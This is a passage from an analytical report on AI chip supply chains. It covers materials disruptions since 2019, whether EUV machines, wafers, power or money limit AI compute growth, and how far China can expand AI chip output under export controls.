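The result also depends on how the market is defined. The packaging figure is the square of TSMC's 90 percent share in a market defined by its own method, CoWoS, and would be lower if the market included Intel's method. Design software is only moderately concentrated when measured by firm. But export bans apply by country, and if 96 percent of the software is American, the index by country is at least 9,216.

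An index for one step also doesn't show whether its suppliers depend on the same companies. Three companies make HBM, but all three buy EUV machines from ASML, which depends on Zeiss. Akimitsu acknowledges that several of his figures are market researchers' estimates and that a company with a large market share may not be able to raise prices. Some of the figures are also old. The often-repeated figure that Taiwan makes 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips comes from a 2021 report, published before TSMC had its fab in Arizona.

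### Materials and what happened when supply stopped

Materials are the best place to check such judgements against events, because governments and wars have interrupted the supply of several since 2019.

Japanese firms make most of the world's **photoresist**. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo has a quarter of the world market and leads in resist for EUV, according to 田宮 (2025), *世界シェア25％！ 東京応化工業が半導体｢EUVフォトレジスト｣で独走する理由*. A fab tunes its process to a particular resist and needs months or longer to qualify another. Stockpiling helps only a little, since resist usually goes bad within about a year.

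In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of three chemicals, including EUV photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch and clean wafers. South Korea had been getting about 92 percent of its photoresist and 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan. That August, Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell almost to zero.

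Samsung and SK hynix nevertheless kept their fabs running. They used up stocks, Samsung obtained EUV resist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and Japan approved some shipments within weeks. The Korean firm SK Materials was mass-producing high-purity hydrogen fluoride gas by mid-2020, but a Korean EUV resist reached Samsung's production lines only around 2022. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. It had restricted exports without banning them, so the episode does not show what a complete halt would have done.

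In July 2026, 台灣大紀元's *中國晶片陷危機 日本斷供光阻劑重創中共* reported a market rumour that Japan had stopped supplying photoresist to China, but the rumour was unconfirmed and so is not evidence either way.

**Silicon wafers.** Five firms make about 90 percent of the world's wafers. They are in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, which makes a joint refusal to sell unlikely, and wafers are easy to store. China produces 87 percent of silicon metal, the raw material for wafers, but it is made from quartz, a common mineral, and making more mainly requires cheap electricity. The purest quartz is rarer. Makers of silicon crystals use it for the crucibles that hold the molten silicon, and much of it comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane shut the mines there in September 2024, but they resumed work within weeks, before any known effect on chip output.

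Fabs use tungsten hexafluoride (WF6) gas to deposit the metal that connects the layers of a chip. Its price rose sharply in June 2026 after a supply shock in Japan. Liang (2026) reported in *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock* that stocks were low and producers could add little supply in the short term. China mines 79 percent of the world's tungsten. According to Akimitsu, tungsten and processed rare earths are the only two minerals for which users could not engineer around a supply interruption in the short run.

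**Neon.** DUV lasers run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon (EUV machines do not need it). Two Ukrainian companies supplied roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon until Russia invaded in February 2022 and both stopped production. Prices rose several-fold, but no major fab is known to have closed for lack of neon. Chipmakers had built up stocks and found other suppliers after prices spiked in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and they recycled more gas after the 2022 invasion. By October 2022, SK hynix was getting about 40 percent of its neon from South Korean producers.

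Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and Qatar produces about 30 percent of the world's supply as a by-product of natural gas. The biggest helium disruption so far began in early 2026, when Iranian strikes damaged Qatar's gas plants and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out. Taiwan looked especially exposed because it had taken nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). If a fab lost 88 percent of its helium supply, a three-month stock would last about three and a half months.

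By late March the spot price of helium had doubled, though only about 2 percent of helium normally trades on the spot market (Fortune, 2026). The rest is sold under long contracts, so most buyers felt the increase later and less. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, raised its helium prices by more than 30 percent on average from July (DIGITIMES, *China moves to build helium reserve*, 2026). Other governments made the shortage worse by protecting their own users. Russia restricted exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026).

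The helium disruption had little effect on chip production. Ten weeks in, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson) found no measurable effect on the industry's output. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected higher helium costs to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each quarter of 2026. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). Qatar's exports were still severely curtailed in October, when the American government declared helium a critical material (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had still not heard of any plant shutting down.

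**Gallium.** China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. It put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned them to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. The price outside China rose sharply. The controls had little effect on the output of AI processors, which are silicon chips and need hardly any gallium. Its main uses are in radio chips, power electronics and the lasers of optical links, so a long shortage would affect data centres through their other equipment. Companies have announced projects to recover gallium in six countries, but Chinese producers could undercut them by lowering prices again. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

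Rare earths are a more serious dependence, because China processes about 90 percent of them. Fabs use small amounts, for example in polishing wafers, but the makers of chip tools need strong rare-earth magnets for the motors in their machines. Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, are roughly a tenth as strong, and manufacturers recover less than 5 percent of old magnets. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks Ford had paused a car plant for lack of magnets. China announced much broader controls that October, including case-by-case reviews of exports for making advanced chips, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce with the United States. No fab is known to have stopped, but toolmakers had only months to look for other sources.

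### Why the fabs mostly kept running

The five main disruptions compare as follows:

| Disruption | Price | Effect on chip output | Time to find other supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese chemicals to South Korea, 2019 | Delays mattered more than price | Fabs kept running | About a year for hydrogen fluoride gas, about three for EUV resist |
| Ukrainian neon, 2022 | Rose several-fold | No known closures | Months |
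| Chinese gallium, from 2023 | Rose sharply outside China | Little or none | Years for new plants |
| Chinese rare earths, 2025 | Rose sharply for some metals | None known, though car plants paused | Years |
| Qatari helium, 2026 | Spot price doubled | None measurable | About four months |

Higher prices did so little damage because, as Akimitsu explains, such inputs are a tiny part of a chip's cost. If an input accounts for a thousandth of the cost, even a tenfold price increase adds less than 1 percent. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, quote a supply-chain analyst at Moody's who says chipmakers can outbid almost every other helium user. Chipmakers buy only about a quarter of the world's helium. If 30 percent of the supply disappears and they still buy as much as before, everyone else gets 40 percent less.

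Fabs can also make their helium last longer by recycling it. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson, so the amount its tools use in one month would last five to ten months. Individual fabs have trouble storing helium because the liquid has to stay close to absolute zero and slowly boils away, as Tom's Hardware explained. Gas suppliers can store far more in underground salt caverns. Caverns in the United States, Germany and Russia held more than the industry uses in a year, according to Petroni and Orru, and Air Products drew on its cavern in Texas to make up for lost supply from Qatar.

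Fabs can outbid other customers for helium only if suppliers are free to sell and ship it. In 2026 the largest producer was the United States, which wanted Taiwan's fabs to stay open, and the sea routes to Taiwan were clear. A country under embargo or an island under blockade would have little helium beyond its own stocks and what it could recycle. Even in the open market, some firms fared worse than others. Polar Semiconductor, a small chipmaker in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers had begun rationing.

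Machines are different for another reason. When ASML may not sell to a customer, no price will bring in a second supplier, and recycling is no help. None of the disruptions since 2019 tested that kind of dependence at a fab with EUV machines. By the four tests, the main steps compare roughly like this:

| Step | Suppliers | Substitutes | Time to replace | Stockpiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | One | DUV multipatterning, at a cost in time and yield | A decade or more | Machines last for years, if serviced |
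| EUV service and parts | ASML and its suppliers | Very few | Unknown | Some parts |
| Leading-edge process know-how | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind | Older processes | Many years without experienced staff | No, but people can move |
| HBM | Three | Slower memory | Several years | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Intel's EMIB and others | One to three years | Not the capacity itself |
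| Design software | Three main firms | Weaker tools, old copies | Years | Partly |
| EUV photoresist | A few, mostly Japanese | Other resists, after testing | One to three years | For months |
| Helium | Several countries | None, but recycling works | Months | Yes, in caverns |
| Neon | Several countries | None, but recycling works | Months | Yes |
| Gallium | China, almost alone | Few | A few years | Yes |
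| Processed rare earths | Mostly China | Much weaker magnets | Years | Yes |

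## Is chip production what limits computing power, or are electricity and money?

The argument's third premise is that chip production limits growth. A data centre needs processors, memory, a building, electricity and money in roughly fixed proportions, and the scarcest of them sets the pace. Companies measure AI data centres in gigawatts (GW), the power that the computing hardware draws. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In these units,

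capacity added in a year = the smallest value of (supply of an input ÷ amount needed per GW)

More of any other input adds nothing until the scarcest one grows, and since 2023 the scarcest input has changed several times.

### Packaging, power, memory and wafers

In 2023 Nvidia could not get enough advanced packaging. That September Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said TSMC was short of capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging process, rather than chips, and that the shortage would last about a year and a half. He was roughly right. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage eased as TSMC expanded from about 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

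Electricity and data-centre space became the next limits, though in 2025 the main limit varied by company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview late that year that he had chips in stock he could not plug in because he lacked finished buildings with power. Bloomberg reported soon afterwards that two completed data centres in Santa Clara could stand empty for years while they waited for electricity. Google, however, was short of chips. Patel says it could not get enough of its own TPUs made to fill its data centres and had to install Nvidia's GPUs as well.

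Memory supply also tightened in 2025, and by the second half of the year the four designers were buying nearly all the world's HBM. Memory makers had lost money in 2023 and had built almost no new fabs since. They are building now, but Patel does not expect those fabs to add much supply before late 2027 or 2028. Some customers have offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of the four designers' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025.

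In 2026, TSMC's 3 nm wafers also ran short. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes a shift from shortages of packaging and power to a shortage of silicon.

### Why wafers became a harder limit

Late in 2025 the four designers took 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS supply and nearly all HBM, but only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers for logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Epoch AI also estimates that for 2025 as a whole they took over 90 percent of CoWoS and HBM and about 12 percent of logic wafers. It infers the number of wafers from TSMC's revenue and estimated prices, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between logic and the other two is far too large to be an error.

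Logic was a less strict limit than HBM because AI used only 11 percent of the supply, so AI companies could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. If AI has a share s of a fixed supply, outbidding everyone else can multiply its supply by at most 1/s. At 11 percent, that is a factor of nine, and AI companies could double their supply by taking only an eighth of everyone else's wafers. AI companies were already buying almost all the HBM, so they could gain little by outbidding other buyers.

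The move to 3 nm changed this. Nvidia made its previous generation of GPUs on a 4 nm process, but Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues expected AI products to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These shares include general-purpose processors and networking chips for AI servers and exclude older processes, so they are not directly comparable with the 11 percent. Still, they would leave AI companies much less capacity to take from other customers. Outbidding all of those customers would raise AI's 3 nm supply by two thirds if its share were 60 percent, and by a sixth if it were 86 percent.

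TSMC cannot quickly add more capacity because it has run out of cleanroom space, the filtered halls that house the machines. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, even after running its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and moving some steps to other fabs.

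Phones are the largest reserve of chip-making capacity that AI could draw on. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3 nm wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, though these would still need memory. Memory makers could likewise shift capacity from ordinary memory to HBM, but each bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, a 25 percent fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. The same wafers would yield additional HBM equal to only 20 to 27 percent of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expected sales to fall by 10 to 15 percent.

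### How many EUV machines a gigawatt needs

New buildings will eventually relieve the shortage of cleanrooms. Patel argues that the machines inside them will then become the limit, and in March 2026 he estimated how many of these machines a gigawatt of computing power requires.

One gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times:

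55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million exposures

The other wafers need about five exposures each on average and bring the total to roughly 2 million. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Together the machines cost around $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of finished data centre capacity costs around $50 billion.

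Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV machines already in fabs. ASML's expected deliveries would bring the total to about 700 by the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt a year, that is enough for 200 GW a year. This ceiling assumes that all the machines are used to make AI chips, which Patel does not expect. He estimates that 20 to 30 GW a year is being added now. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which is about a quarter of the ceiling.

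The least reliable number is the 75 wafers an hour. ASML's NXE:3800E processes more than 220, van Gerven reported in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, and at that speed the same 700 machines would support nearly 600 GW a year.

Much of the gap comes from the dose, the light energy needed per unit area of photoresist. The 220 figure assumes a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. Finer features usually need a higher dose, which slows the machine. ASML rated an older model at 170 wafers an hour for a dose of 20 and 135 for a dose of 30. Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023), in *ASML Dilemma*, explained that the required dose rises exponentially as features shrink, and that ASML's light sources had not kept up.

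A planning rule that ASML published in 2018, as reported by the small technology website Live in the Future, was that one machine could support about 45,000 wafers a month for a single layer. That is 540,000 exposures a year, close to Patel's figure. Machines have become faster since, and the site suggests 60,000 a month as a generous update, which would raise the ceiling to about 250 GW. Patel's speed is therefore probably somewhat low, but the rated speed is much too high for planning.

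The outlook for EUV machine deliveries has also changed since March. ASML delivered 48 machines in 2025, according to a Reuters count cited by Live in the Future. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026, slightly below Patel's 70. It planned to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and was studying another 30 percent increase for 2028. Together, these would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year, which Patel had not expected until around 2030. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed even this and was looking for ways to expand further, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2030.

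The machines should also get faster. TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output 50%* (2026) relays ASML's expectation of 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, gives 400 to 500 as the eventual goal. Starting from 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range, the ceiling moves like this:

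| Assumption | Machines at end of 2030 | Ceiling, GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 200 |
| ASML makes 110 a year from 2028 | 750 | 215 |
| ASML adds 30% every year until 2030 | 860 | 245 |
| Patel's machines, all half as fast again | 700 | 300 |
| Patel's machines at the rated 220 wafers an hour | 700 | Nearly 600 |
| Patel's machines, half their time for AI | 700 | 100 |

ASML's expansion changes the result less than one might expect because each year's deliveries are small compared with the number of machines already in use. Making the machines faster matters more, but the fourth row overstates the gain because fabs can only partly upgrade old machines and higher exposure doses will offset some of the added speed.

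### Could electricity run out first?

Nadella's idle chips show that power can be the tighter limit for a large, well-funded buyer. Utilities may take years to connect a new site. Gas turbines are also scarce, and the three companies that make the most efficient kind can together build only about 60 GW a year for all customers.

Patel argues that data-centre companies can get electricity from many sources. They already generate power on site with ship engines, converted aircraft engines and fuel cells, and he counts at least 16 makers of gas-powered equipment with hundreds of gigawatts of orders. The American grid has about 1,000 GW of capacity, part of which sits idle except during a few peak hours a year. Batteries that covered those hours could free around 200 GW for data centres, if regulators allowed it.

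Buyers can afford inefficient power because chips cost so much more than electricity. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, by Patel's estimate, and doubling the price of electricity would raise that to only about $1.50. Generators that cost $3,500 per kilowatt instead of the usual $1,500 would add just $2 billion to the cost of a $50 billion data centre.

Construction times also favour Patel's view. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, while a fab takes two to three years. Buyers are also competing for chips, which they would have less reason to do if power were the main limit. By March 2026, memory prices had tripled in a year and TSMC had sold out.

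His case is weaker at 200 GW a year. Cooling and conversion losses add 20 to 30 percent, so the sites would need 240 to 260 GW of new supply every year. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted about 585 GW of new renewable capacity worldwide in 2024, most of it solar. Since panels produce nothing at night, its average output is perhaps a fifth of its rating, or about 117 GW, less than half of what the sites would need.

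Workers may also run short. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel recalled that OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that rate, 200 GW would take more than 800,000, roughly the number of electricians in the United States. Dylan Patel agrees that labour is a huge constraint but expects factories, mostly in Asia, to ship data centres in large prefabricated sections. Electricity looks like a local and temporary obstacle at today's pace, but it could be as hard a limit as EUV machines if AI ever came near the maximum computing power those machines allow.

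### Who would pay for it?

At $50 billion per gigawatt, 200 GW a year would cost $10 trillion a year, close to a tenth of the world's economic output. Patel puts investment across the whole supply chain in 2026 at around $1 trillion. On these figures, spending would have to grow tenfold in four years before EUV machines became the limit. The necessary growth would be smaller if other products kept a large share of the machines.

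Customers would have to cover that. A gigawatt of computing rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so each year's 200 GW would need more than $2 trillion in additional annual revenue. AI companies are growing fast enough that this could happen. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $6 billion in February 2026 alone, and Patel thinks it would have grown faster with more compute. But whether customers will spend that much is a forecast about demand, which is much less certain than a count of machines.

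Investors have become more doubtful. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

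Lower share prices do not by themselves lead companies to cancel orders. Nvidia has signed long-term supply contracts worth about $90 billion, and the largest cloud companies can pay for much of their construction from their own cash flow, though smaller ones depend on lenders. In a similar scare in late 2025, investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for the computing it had ordered, and they sold shares in its suppliers Oracle and CoreWeave. Those doubts faded after OpenAI raised $110 billion. The sell-off in autumn 2026 may end differently, and ASML reported strong orders in mid-October, before the worst of the drop in share prices.

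Money also affects chip production with a delay. Memory is scarce in 2026 partly because its makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building. If lenders pulled back now, chips might be plentiful for a year or two, but fewer new fabs would open around 2029 because companies would not have started building them. A government that kept paying for fabs through such a slump would end up with a larger share of production.

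### Older fabs and better use of chips

AI companies could also get around a shortage of EUV machines by using older fabs, since 7 nm chips don't require EUV. Dwarkesh Patel argued for this in the interview and suggested that old fabs might add 50 or 100 GW. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the newer B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion. Part of that threefold gain comes from better design, which engineers could apply to a new 7 nm chip.

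Dylan Patel thinks the comparison makes old chips look better than they are. Large models run on many processors at once, and data move at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, roughly one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors let a single chip do more of the computation, so less data has to cross the slow links. He cites two Chinese models that run about 20 times faster on Nvidia's Blackwell chips than on the older Hopper chips when each user gets 100 tokens a second. But this example partly supports the other side, because Nvidia makes both generations on nearly the same process. Most of the gain must therefore have come from design and networking, and engineers could apply some of those improvements to 7 nm chips.

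Memory is the bigger obstacle to using older fabs. A 7 nm processor still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which logic fabs do not make, and it uses more electricity than a newer processor for the same work. Older fabs would have been little help in 2026, when memory was short. They could help around 2030 if EUV machines were scarce and power was plentiful. Patel accepts that companies may try using them if compute becomes valuable enough.

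AI developers can also get more output from the chips they already have. Patel estimates that Anthropic could offer its Claude Opus model at about half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, because a chip works more efficiently when it processes more requests at once. That would mean four or five times as much output from the same hardware. Anthropic has not done this because customers prefer speed, but in a severe shortage customers might have to accept the slower version.

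Chip companies could also run chips at twice the power density, which might yield 20 percent more output per wafer but makes sense only if wafers are scarcer than electricity. A new kind of memory with vertically stacked cells, which manufacturers hope to introduce around 2030, would store far more per EUV exposure. These improvements raise the limit on computing power for everyone who can get new chips. Better software also helps those who can't, in proportion to the chips they own.

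### From cleanrooms to EUV machines

In 2026 and 2027, cleanroom space for 3 nm logic and memory is the main limit, and electricity holds back particular sites. More EUV machines would help little because fabs have nowhere to put them. Patel expects the machines to become the limit in 2028 or 2029, and this would slow growth more than the 200 GW ceiling suggests.

Going from about 25 GW a year in 2026 to 200 GW in 2030 is an eightfold increase, but in Patel's count the number of EUV machines only doubles. The remaining factor of four has to come from machine time now used to make chips for phones, PCs and other products, and AI companies can take that only once. After 2030, 100 new machines a year would add 14 percent to a base of 700. Even if every machine also became 10 percent faster each year, the yearly output of AI chips, measured in gigawatts, would grow by only about a quarter. To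 keep new compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the work chips do per watt would then have to double every year, compared with a 50 percent yearly increase until 2030.

If chip designers cannot manage that, growth will slow, and the argument's first premise will become weaker. If the stock of compute grew 1.5-fold a year, chips already running would still make up 44 percent of it after two years, compared with 16 percent at the recent pace. A severe shortage of EUV machines would make fabs more valuable, but it would also prolong any existing lead in installed chips.

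## How far can China expand computing power without leading-edge foreign tools?

China is the main test of whether the chokepoints hold, because it has the money, the engineers and a strong motive to get around them. Nobody has sold it an EUV machine, but Chinese fabs now make AI processors, and in 2026 a Chinese company began building immersion DUV machines.

### What the export controls cover and what they miss

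The United States restricts sales to China of AI chips, chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its October 2022 rules cover AI chips above a certain performance and tools for making logic chips at 16 nm or below. Nvidia responded with slower chips for Chinese customers, and a year later the United States restricted most of those too. It added HBM to the restrictions in December 2024. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure, and requires licences for immersion DUV machines. Since September 2024 the licence requirement has covered even the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i models, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

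A licence requirement still allows approved sales. In 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published findings from the sales records of five toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron and ASML. China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. This made up 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. More than half of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold that year went to China.

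The committee traced much of this to controls that name particular companies. A toolmaker barred from supplying one Chinese fab can still supply a new firm that is not yet listed. The committee suspected that Lam had redirected some sales in this way, though it did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. Foreign toolmakers also sold more to restricted Chinese firms as Washington tightened the rules for American toolmakers. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has been on the American list since 2020, but officials kept granting licences for sales to it. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

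The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close much of this gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It would also ban servicing the machines they already own. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which Washington could impose its own on their companies. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales would be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

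The ban on servicing could do more damage than the ban on sales, because China uses ASML's machines to make all its advanced chips. Chinese fabs have begun to prepare by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. YMTC kept producing after it lost its American service staff in 2022, so output seems more likely to decline slowly than to stop suddenly.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego called it too broad and said it might have to wait, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expects enough support for some further restrictions. A few days earlier, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had backed including a group of bills on chip sales in the defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures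 for Defense Bill* (2026)).

### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light, λ, and on its numerical aperture, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ/NA

The half-pitch is the width of one line in a pattern of evenly spaced lines. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. An immersion DUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and has an NA of 1.35. With a practical k₁ of about 0.27, it can print lines down to roughly 39 nm wide, in a pattern that repeats every 77 nm. The finest wires in TSMC's first 7 nm process repeat every 40 nm, which is too fine for an immersion machine to print in a single exposure, though an EUV machine can.

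Fabs have two main ways to make lines closer together than an immersion machine can print in one exposure. They can print every other line, etch those, and then print the lines in between. The second exposure has to land within a few nanometres of the right place, or some wires end up too close together. Alternatively, they can print temporary lines, coat the sides of each with a thin film, and remove the lines. The remaining film forms two lines for every original one, and repeating the process gives four. This method spaces the lines more evenly, but it requires more deposition and etching, and further exposures to cut the lines where the circuit has gaps.

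In the mid-2010s ASML, which had a commercial interest in promoting its EUV machines, projected that a 7 nm process would need 34 critical exposures with immersion alone and 9 with EUV. If each exposure ruined 1 percent of the chips, 91 percent would survive 9 exposures and only 71 percent would survive 34. Output per machine is also lower with immersion alone, although immersion machines are faster. At rated speeds of 330 wafers an hour for immersion and 220 for EUV, an immersion machine can finish the critical layers of about 10 wafers an hour, and an EUV machine about 24.

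SMIC's 7 nm chips drew wide attention in 2023, when Huawei put one in a phone. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes them to DUV machines that China had stockpiled from ASML. SMIC now makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with a more advanced process, N+3. The analysis firm TechInsights found N+3 less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, and the AI Futures Project reports that SMIC does not yet seem to have a viable yield at 5 nm.

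A process with 0.5 defects per square centimetre is much less suitable for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chips have larger dies. The yield formula e^(−DA), where D is defect density and A is die area, gives 61 percent for a phone chip of 1 cm² but less than 4 percent for a die the size of Huawei's Ascend 910B, about 6.7 cm². The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its AI chips on the more mature 7 nm process to nearly 40 percent, from about 20 percent a year earlier.

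### How many AI chips China can make

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which joins two dies in one package. It does about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as roughly 0.76 of an H100. Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips.

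Some of Huawei's dies came from TSMC in Taiwan. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of them for front companies before it stopped deliveries. Huawei's early shipments therefore make SMIC look more productive than it was.

If Huawei packaged all 1.6 million dies as 910Cs, it would have 800,000 chips, or about 610,000 H100-equivalents. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, hoped to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, though the yield on its best chips was only about 20 percent. Counting each Cambricon chip as a 910C, which is generous, brings the two companies' total to about a million H100-equivalents.

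The world's large chip designers, nearly all of them American, would sell about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 if their 2025 sales grew 2.5-fold. The two Chinese companies' plans come to about 4 percent of that. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar estimate for Huawei. He expected its total computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, to fall from 5 percent in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. These plans and forecasts date from 2025, and Chinese companies may have done better or worse, but with a gap of 25 to 1, even large errors would be unlikely to change which side is ahead.

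Memory limits Chinese output more than wafers do. A standard wafer has room for about 80 Ascend dies. At a 40 percent yield, 32 work, so the 1.6 million dies a year in Huawei's plan would take 50,000 wafers, or about 4,200 a month. Allen reported that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025, and Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes plants in Beijing that SMIC is expanding for 7 nm and 14 nm chips. Phones and other products take many of those wafers, but even at a 10 percent yield, Huawei's plan would need only about 17,000 a month.

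Each 910C also needs eight stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had access to about 13 million stacks bought abroad, mostly from Samsung before the American ban. That is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Once those stacks run out, China depends on CXMT, which SemiAnalysis expected to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. Production of Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers uses that many stacks in three and a half months. CXMT's output is low partly because it has far less experience stacking memory dies. Its lack of EUV is not the whole explanation, since Micron made the HBM3E generation without EUV.

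Chinese memory is also slower. Huawei announced its own HBM for the Ascend 950PR, its 2026 chip, that moves 1.6 terabytes a second. Patel estimates that a single HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, and a Rubin GPU has eight stacks.

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack, while using nearly four times the power, according to SemiAnalysis. China has enough electricity for this. But the Huawei system also needs 3,072 stacks of HBM, compared with 576 for the Nvidia rack, and HBM is the component China is shortest of.

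### Chinese tools in Chinese fabs

Outside lithography, Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly. Domestic equipment made up 35 percent of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to industry association figures that Tom's Hardware cites. The share passed 40 percent in etching and deposition and reached 25 percent in measuring equipment. In lithography it was 18 percent, mostly machines for older chips and packaging. Since the end of 2025, fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), YMTC once got about half its tools from American companies and is now moving to fabs with mostly Chinese ones.

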